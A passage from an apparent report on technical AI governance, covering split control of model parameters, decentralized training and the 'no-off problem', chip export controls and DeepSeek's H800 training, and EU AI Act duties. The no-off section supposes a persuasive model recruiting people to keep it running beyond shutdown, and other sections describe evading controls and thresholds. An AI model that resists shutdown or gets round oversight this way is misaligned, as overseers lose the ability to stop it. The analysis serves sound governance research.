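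Alice has only one layer and would have to rebuild nearly everything else, so the split gives Bob much more protection against her than it gives her against him.

The 40% figure is also only an upper bound on security, because H depends on the fastest possible method and Martic and colleagues tried just four. A better method would lower the figure, and they thought that much faster ones probably exist. They also chose the timetable for retraining. For AlexNet, they made the first two cuts in the size of the adjustments to its parameters after half the usual number of steps, and another timetable might have worked better still.

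An attacker may also have information that the 2018 experiments left out. Bob receives the activations from Alice's layer whenever the model runs, so if he also knows the layer's inputs, he has examples of what a replacement must do. Alice could limit this by changing her layer often or restricting which inputs the model accepts, but the experiments tested neither defence.

### Language models whose parts stop fitting

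These experiments are old, and their figures may not apply to large language models. The nearest comparable figure comes from Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues (2026), in *Unextractable Protocol Models*. They work at Pluralis Research, a company that wants many participants to train and run models together over the internet. Their design splits a model into stages of consecutive layers and gives copies of each stage to several participants. A dishonest participant could leave and rejoin under new names until it had collected every stage.

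The participants regularly change how neighbouring stages fit together, so that copies of stages taken at different times won't work together. Suppose that a single number, 6, passes between two stages. The sending stage starts doubling its output to 12, and the receiving stage starts halving its input, so the model still gives the same answer. Later, the two stages add another factor of 5, and the number passing between them becomes 60. Anyone who joins an old copy of the sending stage to a new copy of the receiving stage will get a wrong answer, because the receiver will divide 12 by 10. Real stages exchange thousands of numbers and use random matrices instead of a single factor.

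Long and colleagues found that 10,000 such changes had almost no effect on the output of two small language models. Making a change every 30 seconds added about 3% to the running time. They then joined mismatched parts of Llama 3.2 1B, a model with about a billion parameters. The combined model predicted text about as badly as an untrained one. Retraining it to a modest standard took at least 60% of the computation needed to reach that standard from scratch.

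This attacker has a copy of every part, but from different times, while Bob has matching parts with one missing, so the 60% cannot be compared directly with the earlier 40%. The 60% is also an upper bound, because an attacker who managed to send the same input through the model at both times could compare 12 with 60 and work out the missing factor of 5, with almost no retraining. The researchers argue that this attack is impractical and easy to prevent. They tested their design only in simulations on a single machine, and it relies on most participants being honest.

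### Computing on secrets

Splitting a model by layers gives each holder something useful, whereas a holder's share in secure multiparty computation reveals nothing by itself. Suppose two parties hold 19 and 88 as shares of a hidden parameter, 7. The shares add up to 107, and the parties keep only the last two digits of any result, which leaves 7. To multiply the parameter by an input of 3, each party multiplies its share by 3. One gets 57, and the other gets 264 and keeps 64. These add up to 121, so the answer is 21, and neither party needs to know the parameter to compute it. Multiplying two hidden numbers is harder and requires the parties to exchange messages or prepare extra random numbers in advance.

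A holder cannot use such shares as a head start on retraining. But most recent systems use the method to hide a customer's question, not the model. *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) reports running language models 1.24 to 1.50 times as fast as the previous best system of its kind, which uses two servers. The paper assumes that the servers do not collude and treats the model's parameters as public unless stated otherwise.

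The method remains slow. *Federated Inference* (2026) measured a small test network at 0.4 milliseconds in ordinary form and 74.8 milliseconds with protected arithmetic, roughly 190 times as long, excluding network delay. Going from two parties to five raised the time from under a second to several seconds. *FESC* (2026) cites a paper on a system called PUMA, whose title gives five minutes for secure inference with LLaMA-7B, a larger model.

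Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. Several holders could encrypt a model and divide the key, so that nobody could read a result unless every holder applied their part of the key. In 2018, Martic and colleagues estimated that homomorphic encryption requires more than 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary multiplication, while multiparty computation requires more than 24 times as much.

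Homomorphic encryption has since become much faster. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference*, processed an encrypted 128-token prompt in 366 seconds on one H100, a chip widely used for AI. An older method took 1,652 seconds. You, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TurboFHE*, needed 94.5 seconds on one H100 for a prompt of the same length, and 25.3 seconds on eight. Without encryption, the same model processes such a prompt in well under a second.

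In Fan's system, the server holds the parameters in readable form and only the customer's text is secret, so these times don't show how long a model would take to run under joint control. Hiding the parameters as well would mean multiplying encrypted numbers by other encrypted numbers throughout the model, which takes more computation. The times are also for running a model, not training one.

### Hardware that waits for permission

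Secure hardware is faster because it decrypts the model and runs it normally inside a protected chip. OpenMined's *Moving Beyond the Open vs. Closed AI Debate*, a response to a US government consultation, describes a scheme in which the manufacturer puts a secret key inside the chip and outsiders encrypt the model so that only this key can open it. The chip also produces a fingerprint of the software it is running, so the outsiders can check that it is the software they agreed on. That software could, for example, run the model only if two of three bodies approve: the company, a national regulator and an ethics committee.

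The non-profit OpenMined says that such chips perform about as well as ordinary ones. *SecureInfer* (2025), which splits a language model between protected hardware and an ordinary processor, reports that this is about as fast as running the whole model on the ordinary processor. Neither result tests joint approval. OpenMined acknowledged that its complete system did not yet exist, and *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) also described the use of secure hardware for shared governance as hypothetical.

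| Method | What one holder has | Published cost | What the holders must rely on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting by layers | Some readable layers | Little extra computation | Retraining stays expensive |
| Multiparty computation | A share that reveals nothing alone | About 190 times as long for one small network | Holders do not pool their shares |
| Homomorphic encryption | Part of a key | 25 to 366 seconds for a short prompt, with readable parameters | Holders do not pool their keys |
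| Secure hardware | A vote on whether to run the model | Near ordinary speed, without joint approval | The chip is secure and no other copy exists |

Secure hardware is the method most like the coded locks on nuclear weapons. The whole model is inside the chip, so someone who breaks the chip's protection gets all of it. The company that trained the model may also have kept another copy. Training the model inside the protected hardware from the start would reduce this risk. The three voting bodies would still have to trust the chip's manufacturer, which none of them could easily check.

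### Parts that contributors can withdraw

Contributors to a model may want the power to withdraw their own part but not to stop the whole model. *FlexOlmo*, a language model released in 2025, lets organisations that own data do this. Each organisation starts with the same public model and trains a separate module, called an expert, on its own data. A router selects which experts process each piece of text. If an organisation withdraws, the operator can remove its expert and keep using the others.

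The complete model in *FlexOlmo* (2025) has eight experts and 37 billion parameters, of which 20 billion are active at a time. A smaller version with four experts averaged 47.8 across several tests. A model trained on all the data together averaged 51.5, but used twice as much computation. When the jointly trained model used the same amount of computation as the four-expert version, and half the data, it averaged 46.3. Separate training may therefore reduce performance somewhat, but not enough to make the approach useless.

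In this arrangement, a contributor who wants to withdraw an expert depends on the operator, because the contributor cannot remotely delete the operator's copy. The contributor therefore needs a contract or a law that makes the operator remove it. Unlike Alice, the contributor also cannot stop a particular use by refusing to answer.

In *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried a looser arrangement. They collected 61 language models from academic researchers and combined up to 32 of them in 14 different ways. The combined systems showed beneficial emergent behaviour, solving more than 15% of the problems that every individual model had failed.

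The most successful methods trained the contributed models on one another's work. Methods that only chose the best model for each question improved less as the number of models grew, and sometimes got worse. But a model trained on another's answers may keep what it learned after the other model leaves. Contributors can therefore withdraw more cleanly from systems that only choose among models, although those systems benefit less from having many contributors.

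OpenMined would instead divide a model by subject. Some models look facts up in a separate database, so a company could remove the material on biology or let a different group decide who may use it. A database is easier to inspect than a layer because people can read it. Restricting the database would not remove biology the model learned in training, or stop a user from supplying the missing facts.

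### A model that nobody can switch off

If Alice and Bob have the only copies of their layers, either can stop the model. Large networks of participants usually store several copies of each part to keep the model working when somebody leaves, so no single participant can stop it.

Suppose a model has ten stages, each held by a different party. If any one party refuses to take part, the model stops. Now suppose that each stage has 20 copies, held by 200 parties in all. Even if each party independently has a one-half chance of leaving, the chance that some stage loses all 20 copies is only about one in 100,000 (10 × 0.5<sup>20</sup>). Otherwise, the model would keep running, though more slowly.

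Long (2024), in *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem*, considers the difficulty of shutting a model down the most serious long-term risk of training and running models across networks of separately owned computers. A company can shut down its own data centres on the orders of a few people. To stop a model running on a network, participants would have to withdraw their computers at about the same time, even though they could make money by staying if the model was valuable. New participants would have to turn down the same money. A persuasive model might also recruit people to keep it running.

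If a network were training a dangerous model, outsiders could try to stop the training by joining and sending bad updates. But the network's designers need to detect bad updates to stop cheats, and good detection would also block this sabotage. Long suggests that the only remaining option might then be physical, such as disrupting communications infrastructure.

He still argues that these networks would reduce the overall risk from AI, because their training methods would be public and no company would control the model alone. Pluralis builds such networks, so he has an interest in this conclusion. Public training methods would let outsiders study how a model was made, but would not help them stop the model.

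Keeping the parameters secret makes the problem worse. Long and colleagues (2026) accept that nobody could inspect or disable the parameters of a model protected by their method. This prevents some safety tests and could help people who want to run harmful services. Long and colleagues suggest that a varied group of participants monitor the model together and publish measurements of its behaviour. That may reveal a problem, but the participants would still need a way to act on it.

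### Deadlock and vetoes

A small group of holders may have the opposite problem of being unable to keep its model running. Forethought, a research organisation, gives a detailed example in its note *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), in which several democracies build artificial general intelligence (AGI). The note defines AGI as AI that can do nearly all economically useful work more cheaply than people. Forethought describes the note as work in progress and expects many of its details to be wrong.

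The note suggests nine founding countries, including the United States, Britain, Japan and Germany, each holding part of the model's encrypted parameters. Two thirds of the founders would have to agree before anyone could decrypt the parameters, so six countries could unlock the model and four could block it.

Requiring six of the nine countries to agree is much less fragile than requiring all nine. If each country is available and willing 95% of the time, independently of the rest, all nine will agree only 63% of the time (0.95<sup>9</sup>), while at least six will agree more than 99.9% of the time. Real refusals would not be independent, because allies often take the same side. Even so, a two-thirds rule would prevent one lost key or one hostile government from making the model unusable.

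The lower threshold makes collusion easier, since six countries could use the model against the other three. Forethought would also give the leaders of every founding country access to switches that shut down the project's data centres, to stop the United States, which would host half the computing power, from taking over once the project had succeeded. But if each government could use its switch alone, any of them could threaten a shutdown to win a concession on trade or defence.

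The cost of replacing a missing part limits this kind of threat. If Bob can rebuild Alice's layer for $40 million, he has little reason to pay her more than that for her consent. A part that is cheap to replace therefore protects the other holders from blackmail, but it also weakens its owner's veto. Making retraining harder or easier reduces one of these dangers but increases the other.

The project's voting rules are a similar compromise. The United States would have 52% of the votes and could decide most questions alone. Major decisions, such as whether to deploy a model, would need two thirds of the votes and the support of two thirds of the founders, so both the United States and some other members would have to agree. Forethought prefers this arrangement to a project led by the United Nations, partly because it would be less likely to reach a stalemate like those in the Security Council.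 It still lists bureaucracy and falling behind competitors among its drawbacks.

Once six countries have decrypted the parameters, whoever operates the computers may be able to copy them and run the model again without asking. To keep their control, the founders would have to keep the decrypted parameters inside protected hardware, or use a method that requires every holder to take part in every calculation.

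### Agreeing to a run without knowing what it will do

Holders of a divided model are unlikely to review each calculation separately, because a language model needs about 1,000 passes through its layers to produce a 1,000-token answer. In practice, a holder would leave a computer running that automatically approved every request meeting certain conditions. Those conditions would matter more than the holder's right to refuse. Eisenhower similarly gave advance authority to use nuclear weapons in air defence.

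Even a holder who considered each run might not know enough to decide whether to allow it. In the two-party scheme, Alice can see the input and Bob can see the output. A third party holding some of the middle layers would see only activations, which look like long lists of numbers. With multiparty computation or homomorphic encryption, the holders may see neither the question nor the answer. These methods stop the holders from misusing the model, but also from noticing when someone else misuses it.

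Dividing the parameters does not make a model easier to inspect, because a single layer has no useful behaviour that a regulator can test. Secure hardware can prove which software is running, but not that the model will give a safe answer, so all the holders could approve a run in good faith and still receive instructions for a weapon.

A regulator that held one of the parts could use its veto to stop the model from running until it had tested the complete system, and could require another test after every change to the parameters. The holders could also agree to run the model only with software that screens questions and answers for danger. Secure hardware could confirm that the software was in place, but someone would still have to measure how often the screening failed.

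## Export controls on the links between AI chips

The United States has tried to act before there is a model to divide, by limiting how fast the chips that train one can exchange data. Under an October 2022 rule, Chinese companies could still buy very powerful chips as long as the connections between them were slow enough. The United States changed the rule a year later.

### Why the links matter

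One chip would take far too long to train a large model, so companies use thousands at once. In the simplest arrangement, each group of chips holds a complete copy of the model and works on different examples. After every step, the groups average their adjustments to the parameters to keep the copies identical, and the next step can't begin until this averaging is finished.

As an invented example, suppose a model has 10 billion parameters and each step takes one second of calculation. At two bytes per parameter, the adjustments total 20 gigabytes (GB), and a common way of averaging them requires each group to send about twice that.

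| Speed of the link in each direction | Time to send 40 GB | Total time per step |
|---|---|---|
| 450 GB per second | 0.09 seconds | 1.09 seconds |
| 200 GB per second | 0.2 seconds | 1.2 seconds |
| 1 gigabit (0.125 GB) per second, a fast internet connection | 320 seconds | 321 seconds |

Going from the first speed to the second makes training about 10% slower, and going to the third makes it nearly 300 times slower. Real systems calculate while some of the data is in transit, which reduces the delay, but they may also split single layers among chips, which adds traffic.

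The buyer of exported AI chips is the integrator, who connects them into a larger system. A government can check the chips as they leave the country but usually can't see what the buyer builds. A limit on each chip's own connections is an interface rule that the government can apply at the border.

### Two tests, and chips that failed only one

*Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), a rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, required a licence to export a chip to China only if the chip met two tests. The bureau would normally refuse the licence.

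The first test was whether the chip could exchange at least 600 GB per second with chips other than its working memory. The second was whether its performance score reached 4,800. The score is the chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. For example, a chip that performs 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers scores 300 × 16 = 4,800.

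The rule also covered chips that were "programmable to have" the faster connection, so a manufacturer could not avoid it by selling a chip with a slow setting that the customer could undo. Officials took both figures from the highest ones claimed in the manufacturer's manual or brochure, so they could easily check the rule without opening a chip or visiting a data centre. The rule applied only to chips that met both tests, which left out powerful chips with slow connections, such as those for video games.

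Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the leading AI chips, soon offered Chinese customers the A800 and then the H800, which had nearly the same computing power as its A100 and H100 but slower links. Each score below is Nvidia's published computing speed for 16-bit numbers multiplied by 16, and each link speed is the total for both directions.

| Chip | Performance score | Link between chips | Met both 2022 tests? | Restricted by the 2023 thresholds? |
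|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 GB per second | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 GB per second | No | Yes |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 GB per second | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 GB per second | No | Yes |
| H20 (later) | about 2,400 | 900 GB per second | No | No |
| H200 (later) | about 15,800 | 900 GB per second | Yes | Yes |

Whether Nvidia gamed the rule depends on the rule's purpose. The H800's link really was slower, whereas electricity traders in California were paid for relieving congestion they had not relieved. If the bureau only wanted slower links, the H800 met that goal. But the bureau had said it wanted to limit China's ability to obtain advanced chips and develop AI for military and surveillance purposes, and the H800 did little to serve that aim.

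### From links to density

A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security removed the link test. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) explained that some chips outside the first rule could train AI models nearly as well as the restricted ones. The bureau kept the performance score, now called total processing performance, and added performance density, which is the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres.

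| Rule | Link | Performance score | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | At least 600 GB per second | At least 4,800 | No test |
| October 2023, upper tier | No test | At least 4,800 | Any |
| October 2023, upper tier | No test | At least 1,600 | At least 5.92 |
| October 2023, lower tier | No test | 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 |
| October 2023, lower tier | No test | At least 1,600 | 3.2 to below 5.92 |

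A chip fell into a tier if it matched either of that tier's rows. The bureau would normally refuse to let upper-tier data-centre chips go to China. A seller could send lower-tier chips after notifying the bureau and waiting 25 days, unless officials objected.

The density test addressed the risk that buyers would combine several smaller chips to replace one restricted chip, a practice that an official quoted by Export Compliance Daily called "chiplet workarounds". For example, a chip that scores 4,800 and measures 800 square millimetres has a density of 6. If the manufacturer divides the design into three equal chips, each scores 1,600 on about 267 square millimetres. The density is still 6, so all three remain in the upper tier. To avoid that tier, the manufacturer has to spread the same computing power over more silicon, which costs more, or make chips that score below 1,600. A buyer of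 very small chips then needs many more connections to join them.

The bureau exempted chips that scored below 4,800 and were not "designed or marketed" for data centres. Whether a chip was exempt therefore depended partly on how the company advertised it.

Under the first rule, Nvidia had reduced the link's speed and kept the computing power. Its next chip for China, the H20, had the full 900 GB/s link but much less computing power. With an area of about 814 square millimetres, the H20 had a density of about 2.9 and fell just outside both tiers of the second rule.

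### What DeepSeek trained on H800s

In a December 2024 technical report, the Chinese company DeepSeek said it had trained its language model V3 on 2,048 H800 chips, in servers of eight. The model has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each fragment of text. The final training took 2.788 million chip-hours, or about eight weeks if every chip ran continuously. DeepSeek put the cost at $5.576 million, assuming a rent of $2 per chip-hour and excluding earlier research and experiments. It later reported using 512 H800s to train its reasoning model R1 from a version of V3.

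DeepSeek's engineers designed V3 around the slow links. They sent each fragment of text to at most four servers and had the chips calculate while data was moving. They also set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip for communication. During training, they avoided splitting single layers among chips, since such splitting depends heavily on fast links.

Nvidia's cut affected only the connections within servers. Data moved between servers over a separate network, at about a third of the speed that DeepSeek measured inside each server. That network was already far below the 2022 limit, so the rule did not affect the slowest part of the system.

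This is DeepSeek's own account, and it covers the chips used for particular training runs rather than all the chips the company owned. It is still strong evidence that a capable team could train a leading model on chips designed to meet the 2022 rule.

### Did the first rule fail or buy time?

The argument that the rule failed starts with the bureau's admission that unrestricted chips were nearly as useful for training as restricted ones. Chinese companies could buy the unrestricted chips legally for about a year, and the 2023 revision could not undo those sales. DeepSeek published its report on V3 more than a year after the revision, so the chips remained useful after the gap in the rule had closed.

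The rule may have delayed DeepSeek, which had to spend skilled engineers' time and part of every chip on a problem that H100 users had in a milder form. The 20 reserved units were about 15% of each chip. Even if the rule caused all of that loss, it would account for only about $0.8 million of DeepSeek's estimated $5.6 million training cost. The true figure is probably lower, because training on H100s also uses some capacity for communication. The engineers' time may have cost more, but DeepSeek published its methods, so other companies could use them without repeating the work.

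The link test by itself therefore seems to have delayed Chinese companies very little. Broader limits on the number and power of chips may have delayed them more, but nobody can observe what they would have trained without those limits. Smuggling also makes the effect hard to judge. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, cites an estimate that more than a million downgraded Nvidia chips have reached China through grey markets since October 2022.

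A link limit might still work. The invented example suggests that the 2022 threshold allowed links nearly as good for training as the fastest ones. A much lower threshold would have had a much larger effect.

### The rules since 2023

Link bandwidth briefly became a reason to control chips again. In April 2025, Nvidia told investors that the government now required a licence for the H20 and for any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, link bandwidth or a combination of the two. That summer, the government agreed to let H20 sales resume.

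The US government then moved to allow exports of much more powerful chips, including the H200, which has the full-speed link that the first rule had kept from China. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes the H200 as well suited to large-scale training and cites an estimate that it is six times as powerful as the H20. In February 2026, the report described the timing of shipments as uncertain.

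According to Compute Law Blog's *Export control compliance for running advanced AI chips*, since January 2026 the bureau has considered direct exports from the United States case by case if a chip scores below 21,000 and exchanges less than 6,500 GB per second with its memory. The H200 is below both limits. The 2022 rule left out traffic between a chip and its own memory, which the second limit covers. Neither limit applies to links between chips.

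Some proposals would instead build controls into the chips. The Chip Security Act, introduced in the Senate in May 2025, would require advanced chips to have security mechanisms before export. CSIS says these mechanisms may include periodic checks of a chip's location. Such checks would help officials find smuggled chips but would not limit what a lawful owner could assemble.

### Chips that work only in small groups

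A stricter link limit would let each chip communicate quickly only with a fixed set of others. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, describes two ways to do this. The chips themselves could block fast connections to chips outside the set, or a few dozen chips could share a single slow connection to everything outside their group.

Rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* lists fixed sets among the features that could make chips eligible for easier export. The bureau and other government agencies would certify them.

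An owner could still use a group of chips at full speed to run a model, adapt one or train a small one. The largest training runs, which typically keep tens of thousands of chips working closely together for months, would become slow and expensive. The proposal relies on the fact that a group answering written questions exchanges little data with the outside, while groups training one model together exchange a great deal. In Simon's terms, running many copies of a model is nearly decomposable, unlike ordinary training.

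Harack and colleagues cite calculations suggesting that governments would have to limit connections between groups of chips to about 1 megabit per second if they wanted to make training roughly 100 times as difficult, after accounting for better training methods. The 2022 threshold was 4.8 million times as high, and it applied to each chip rather than to a whole group.

At 1 megabit per second, a group could still send around 30,000 four-byte fragments of text each second. But loading a 100 GB model would take more than nine days, so operators would need another way to bring models in. That second route would need its own interface rule, because owners could otherwise use it to carry training results between groups.

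The limit would not stop groups from exchanging text, so an owner could connect many smaller models into one system. Harack and colleagues warn that builders might avoid safeguards this way, and that automated tests of one model may not show how it will work with others.

### Who would hold the keys?

If the chips enforce the limit, each needs a list of the other chips it may connect to, signed with a secret key. The manufacturer could sign the list once at the factory, but AI chips often fail, and replacing one would require a new signature. Whoever kept the key could therefore decide whether a customer could replace the failed chips in a group.

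That power could go to the manufacturer, the exporting government or an international body. Harack and colleagues, discussing the related idea of licensing chips, point out that even the country under inspection could run the licensing system if the inspectors could see what it did. This would be easier for the buyer to accept, but the inspectors would have to detect violations instead of preventing them.

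Licensing is more restrictive than fixed groups of chips because it can stop a chip from doing ordinary work. In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, Petrie (2024) describes firmware (software built into a device) that would disable a chip unless it had an up-to-date licence from a regulator. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara and colleagues (2025) discuss similar licences for cases where the risks justify them or the owner is less trusted. A fixed group would need no licence renewals, so its owner would face less risk of a sudden shutdown.

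Buyers would still have to trust that a chip contained no hidden control, because Harack and colleagues know of no way to check the most advanced chips completely without destroying them, or to prove that two chips are identical. The seller's problem is that the buyer possesses the chip and can spend years attacking it. A 2024 report about on-chip controls from the think tank CNAS proposes secure physical mechanisms for enforcing rules, but Harack and colleagues think tampering is very hard to prevent when a government is willing to invest heavily in it.

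Limiting the network instead of the chips avoids some of these problems, but staff could undo the limit by changing the cables. Inspectors would have to record the original layout and monitor it with cameras or other sensors. There are too many AI chips to inspect each one often, but inspectors could visit a sample of sites.

### Training with little communication

Fixed groups work only while training needs heavy traffic between them, and researchers have been reducing that traffic. In one family of methods, each group trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before the groups average their changes. Google DeepMind researchers reported in 2023 that DiLoCo, one such method, worked as well as ordinary training in a test with eight groups while communicating 500 times less. The models in their experiments had at most a few hundred million parameters.

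In the earlier example, the groups exchanged 40 GB at every step, which took 320 seconds over a fast internet connection. If they exchange that much data only once every 500 steps, the delay averages 0.64 seconds per step, so each step takes 1.64 seconds instead of 321. At 1 megabit per second, the average delay would still be 640 seconds. A limit set at ordinary internet speeds would therefore not stop this method, but a limit of 1 megabit per second still would.

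The company Prime Intellect tried this at a larger scale in 2024, training the 10-billion-parameter model INTELLECT-1 on up to 14 servers across three continents. It reported 400 times less traffic than in ordinary training, with the chips in use 83% to 96% of the time. By 2025, public projects were training models with tens of billions of parameters across scattered sites, though some were only further training existing models.

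Training on this scale still used far less computation than training at the leading companies. A common estimate is that training takes six operations for each active parameter and each fragment of text. INTELLECT-1 learned from about 1 trillion fragments. V3 learned from 14.8 trillion and had about 3.7 times as many active parameters, so by this estimate its training took about 55 times as much computation.

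Memory may be a more lasting obstacle than traffic. These methods usually need each group to hold a full copy of the model, and ordinary training uses about 16 bytes of memory per parameter. A group of 32 chips with 80 GB each has 2,560 GB, enough for about 160 billion parameters before counting other data. V3 has more than four times as many parameters, so its builders would have to split each copy across groups, which requires traffic at every step, or keep part of it in slower memory. Pluralis Research is trying to make splitting across groups practical with its networks.

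Training across distant sites would also fall outside American rules based on distance. The Bureau of Industry and Security defines a supercomputer partly by the computing power within a space of 41,600 cubic feet, and says that computers joined over the internet across long distances do not qualify. A threshold on total training computation, like the one in the EU AI Act, would still apply no matter how far apart a company placed its chips.

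Harack and colleagues advise governments to assume that training can be distributed across data centres with little loss of efficiency, although they do not demonstrate this. If it can, inspectors would have to monitor small data centres as well as the few enormous ones.

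## The EU AI Act: separate duties for models and systems

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets separate legal duties for a general-purpose model, a system built on that model, and the use of that system in a particular workplace. A different party can be responsible for each.

A general-purpose AI model can competently do many distinct tasks, and other companies can build it into their own products. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10<sup>23</sup> operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. A model that can only transcribe speech does not qualify, however much computation its training took. The Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, but they do not bind companies because only the EU's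 Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### One triage tool, three parties

Suppose a company trains a large language model and sells online access to it. A software firm uses the model in a tool that reads nurses' notes on patients arriving at an emergency department and suggests the order in which doctors should see the patients. A hospital buys the tool. Under the Act, the company is the provider of the model, the software firm is the provider of the system, and the hospital is the deployer.

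The Act lists emergency triage among its high-risk uses, which carry the strictest duties. A medical device also counts as high-risk if EU product law requires an outside body to assess it.

| Party | What it must assess | Main supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Model company | What the model can and can't do and, for the most advanced models, dangers such as cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control | The Commission's AI Office |
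| Software firm | The tool as a means of triage, including its data, accuracy, robustness and human oversight | National authority |
| Hospital | How its own staff use the tool, and how the tool may affect patients' rights | National authority |

The software firm must complete a conformity assessment before selling the tool, to check that it meets the high-risk requirements. The model company does not have to consider triage in particular and probably does not know the tool exists.

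### What the documents reveal

Article 53 of the Act requires the model company to prepare two sets of documents and keep both up to date. According to the text reproduced by Better Regulation, one set covers how the company trained and tested the model and the results of its evaluation, and regulators can request it. The other goes to firms that build on the model. It must give them a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations and enable them to meet their own duties.

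The European Commission's *Annex XII* lists what the second set must contain at least, including the model's intended tasks, architecture, number of parameters, licence and permitted uses, the software it works with, and the type and source of its training data. The list omits some of the information that the firm in the example would most want.

| The software firm's question | What the model company must provide |
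|---|---|
| How long a note can the model read? | The maximum size of inputs |
| Did it learn from medical records? | The type and source of the data, but not necessarily each collection |
| How often does it overlook the word "no" in "no chest pain"? | No specific figure, only a good understanding of its limitations |
| How did it perform in safety tests? | Nothing specific, although the AI Office can request the results |

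Trade secret protection also limits the duty to inform other firms. A model company might therefore describe its data as "licensed medical literature and public web pages" and decline to name the publishers. The AI Office can see more, in confidence, but the firm building a tool on the model may not get those details.

Companies that release a model and its parameters under a free and open-source licence do not have to provide either set of documents unless the model is among the most advanced. The software firm can run any test on its own copy of an open-source model, but it has to pay for the tests.

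The software firm must in turn give the hospital instructions. According to Mondaq's *Trade secrets in the AI era*, these include the tool's purpose, measures of its accuracy and details of its data. The hospital may therefore receive accuracy figures for the tool even if the firm never received any for the model.

### When a later party becomes the provider

The current text of the European Commission's *Article 25* sets out when these roles change. A later party becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on the system, substantially modifies it, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. For example, if the hospital bought a general office assistant and set it up to rank emergency patients, the hospital would take on a provider's duties, including the conformity assessment.

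The assistant's original provider would then have to help. Under amendments that took effect in July 2026, known as the Digital Omnibus, this help includes technical documentation, information about known limitations and ways the system fails, and access for testing. But the original provider does not have to provide any of this if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A sentence to that effect in the terms of sale can leave the hospital with all the duties but no right under this rule to the information it needs to fulfil them.

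Another paragraph requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with each supplier of a model, tool or component, setting out the information and access the supplier will give. In *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, Schnurr (2026) finds it unclear whether this duty still applies to a supplier that has forbidden high-risk use. Schnurr wrote the paper for CERRE, a Brussels think tank, in a series that received support or input from companies including Apple and Microsoft.

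A substantial modification is a change that was not foreseen in the first conformity assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. Schnurr points out that providers can therefore choose strategically how broadly to define the assessment. If the software firm declares in advance that it will retrain the tool every month and may replace the underlying model, it may avoid a new assessment each time. The changes must stay within the limits of the original risk assessment, so a broad plan should require more testing at the start.

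A provider can also argue that its system is not high-risk because it only prepares material for a human decision. The software firm might market its tool as a note summariser, even though the summaries put certain patients at the top of the screen. National authorities can overrule such a claim only if they find the tool.

### Faults between the parts

The triage tool could fail even if all three parties did their work well. Suppose the model reads complete notes accurately, but the software firm's retrieval program sends it only the latest page. Nurses at this hospital record heart conditions on the first page, and on a busy night they follow the tool's ranking because they assume it has read everything. The model company could not have found this fault by testing the model, and the software firm would have found it only by testing with notes laid out like this hospital's.

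Schnurr describes a larger case, in which a hospital connects four systems from different vendors. System A estimates the risk of surgery, B advises on anaesthetic, C watches for patients getting worse on the ward, and D helps to allocate beds. Each has passed its own assessment. B and C use A's scores, and D uses C's.

The vendor of A then releases an update that makes its scores more accurate for elderly patients. Suppose, using invented figures, that C monitors a patient closely if A estimates the risk of death at 10% or more. A used to estimate an 80-year-old patient's risk at 12% and now estimates it at 8%, so C switches to looser alarms and alerts the nurses later than before. Nobody has changed C, but its makers tested it with A's old scores.

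The update was part of a plan that A's vendor had declared in advance, so it is probably not a substantial modification of A. It doesn't modify C at all. The risk of the combination has changed, but the combination may never have been assessed, so there may be no assessment to repeat. Boeing held all the separate safety analyses of the 737 MAX, but here each vendor has its own records, and the hospital that joined the systems may not have the skill or access to compare them.

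### Where the Act counts operations

The Act also places extra duties on providers of models with "systemic risk", meaning models whose capabilities match those of the most advanced models and could cause harm on a large scale. It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training takes more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations in total. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model will pass this threshold, which may be before training starts. The provider must also evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft and attack.

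At an estimated six operations per active parameter for each fragment of text, the final training of DeepSeek's V3 took about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a third of the threshold. A capable model can therefore fall below the threshold, but the Commission may still designate it as having systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. A company whose model exceeds the threshold can argue that the model is not among the most advanced, but it can't use its safeguards as grounds for avoiding the classification.

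A second dividing line concerns when a firm that modifies somebody else's model becomes the provider of a new one. The Act does not specify this, but the European Commission decided that it should happen only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats a modification that takes more than a third as much computation as the original training as an indication of such a change.

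The software firm in the example is far below that line. Suppose it trains the model further on 200,000 old triage notes of 500 fragments each, 10<sup>8</sup> in all, and the model has 10<sup>11</sup> active parameters. This takes about 6 × 10<sup>11</sup> × 10<sup>8</sup> = 6 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations. If the original training took 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, the line is at 10<sup>25</sup>, which is more than 160,000 times what the firm used. The firm is still the provider of the triage system, but it doesn't become the provider of a model. The Commission expects few modifications to reach the line at present.

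### Arranging work to stay below a line

A developer could try to stay below the first threshold by dividing its training into smaller pieces. The European Commission anticipated several ways of doing this. The figures below are invented.

| Arrangement | Operations that count | Above 10<sup>25</sup>? |
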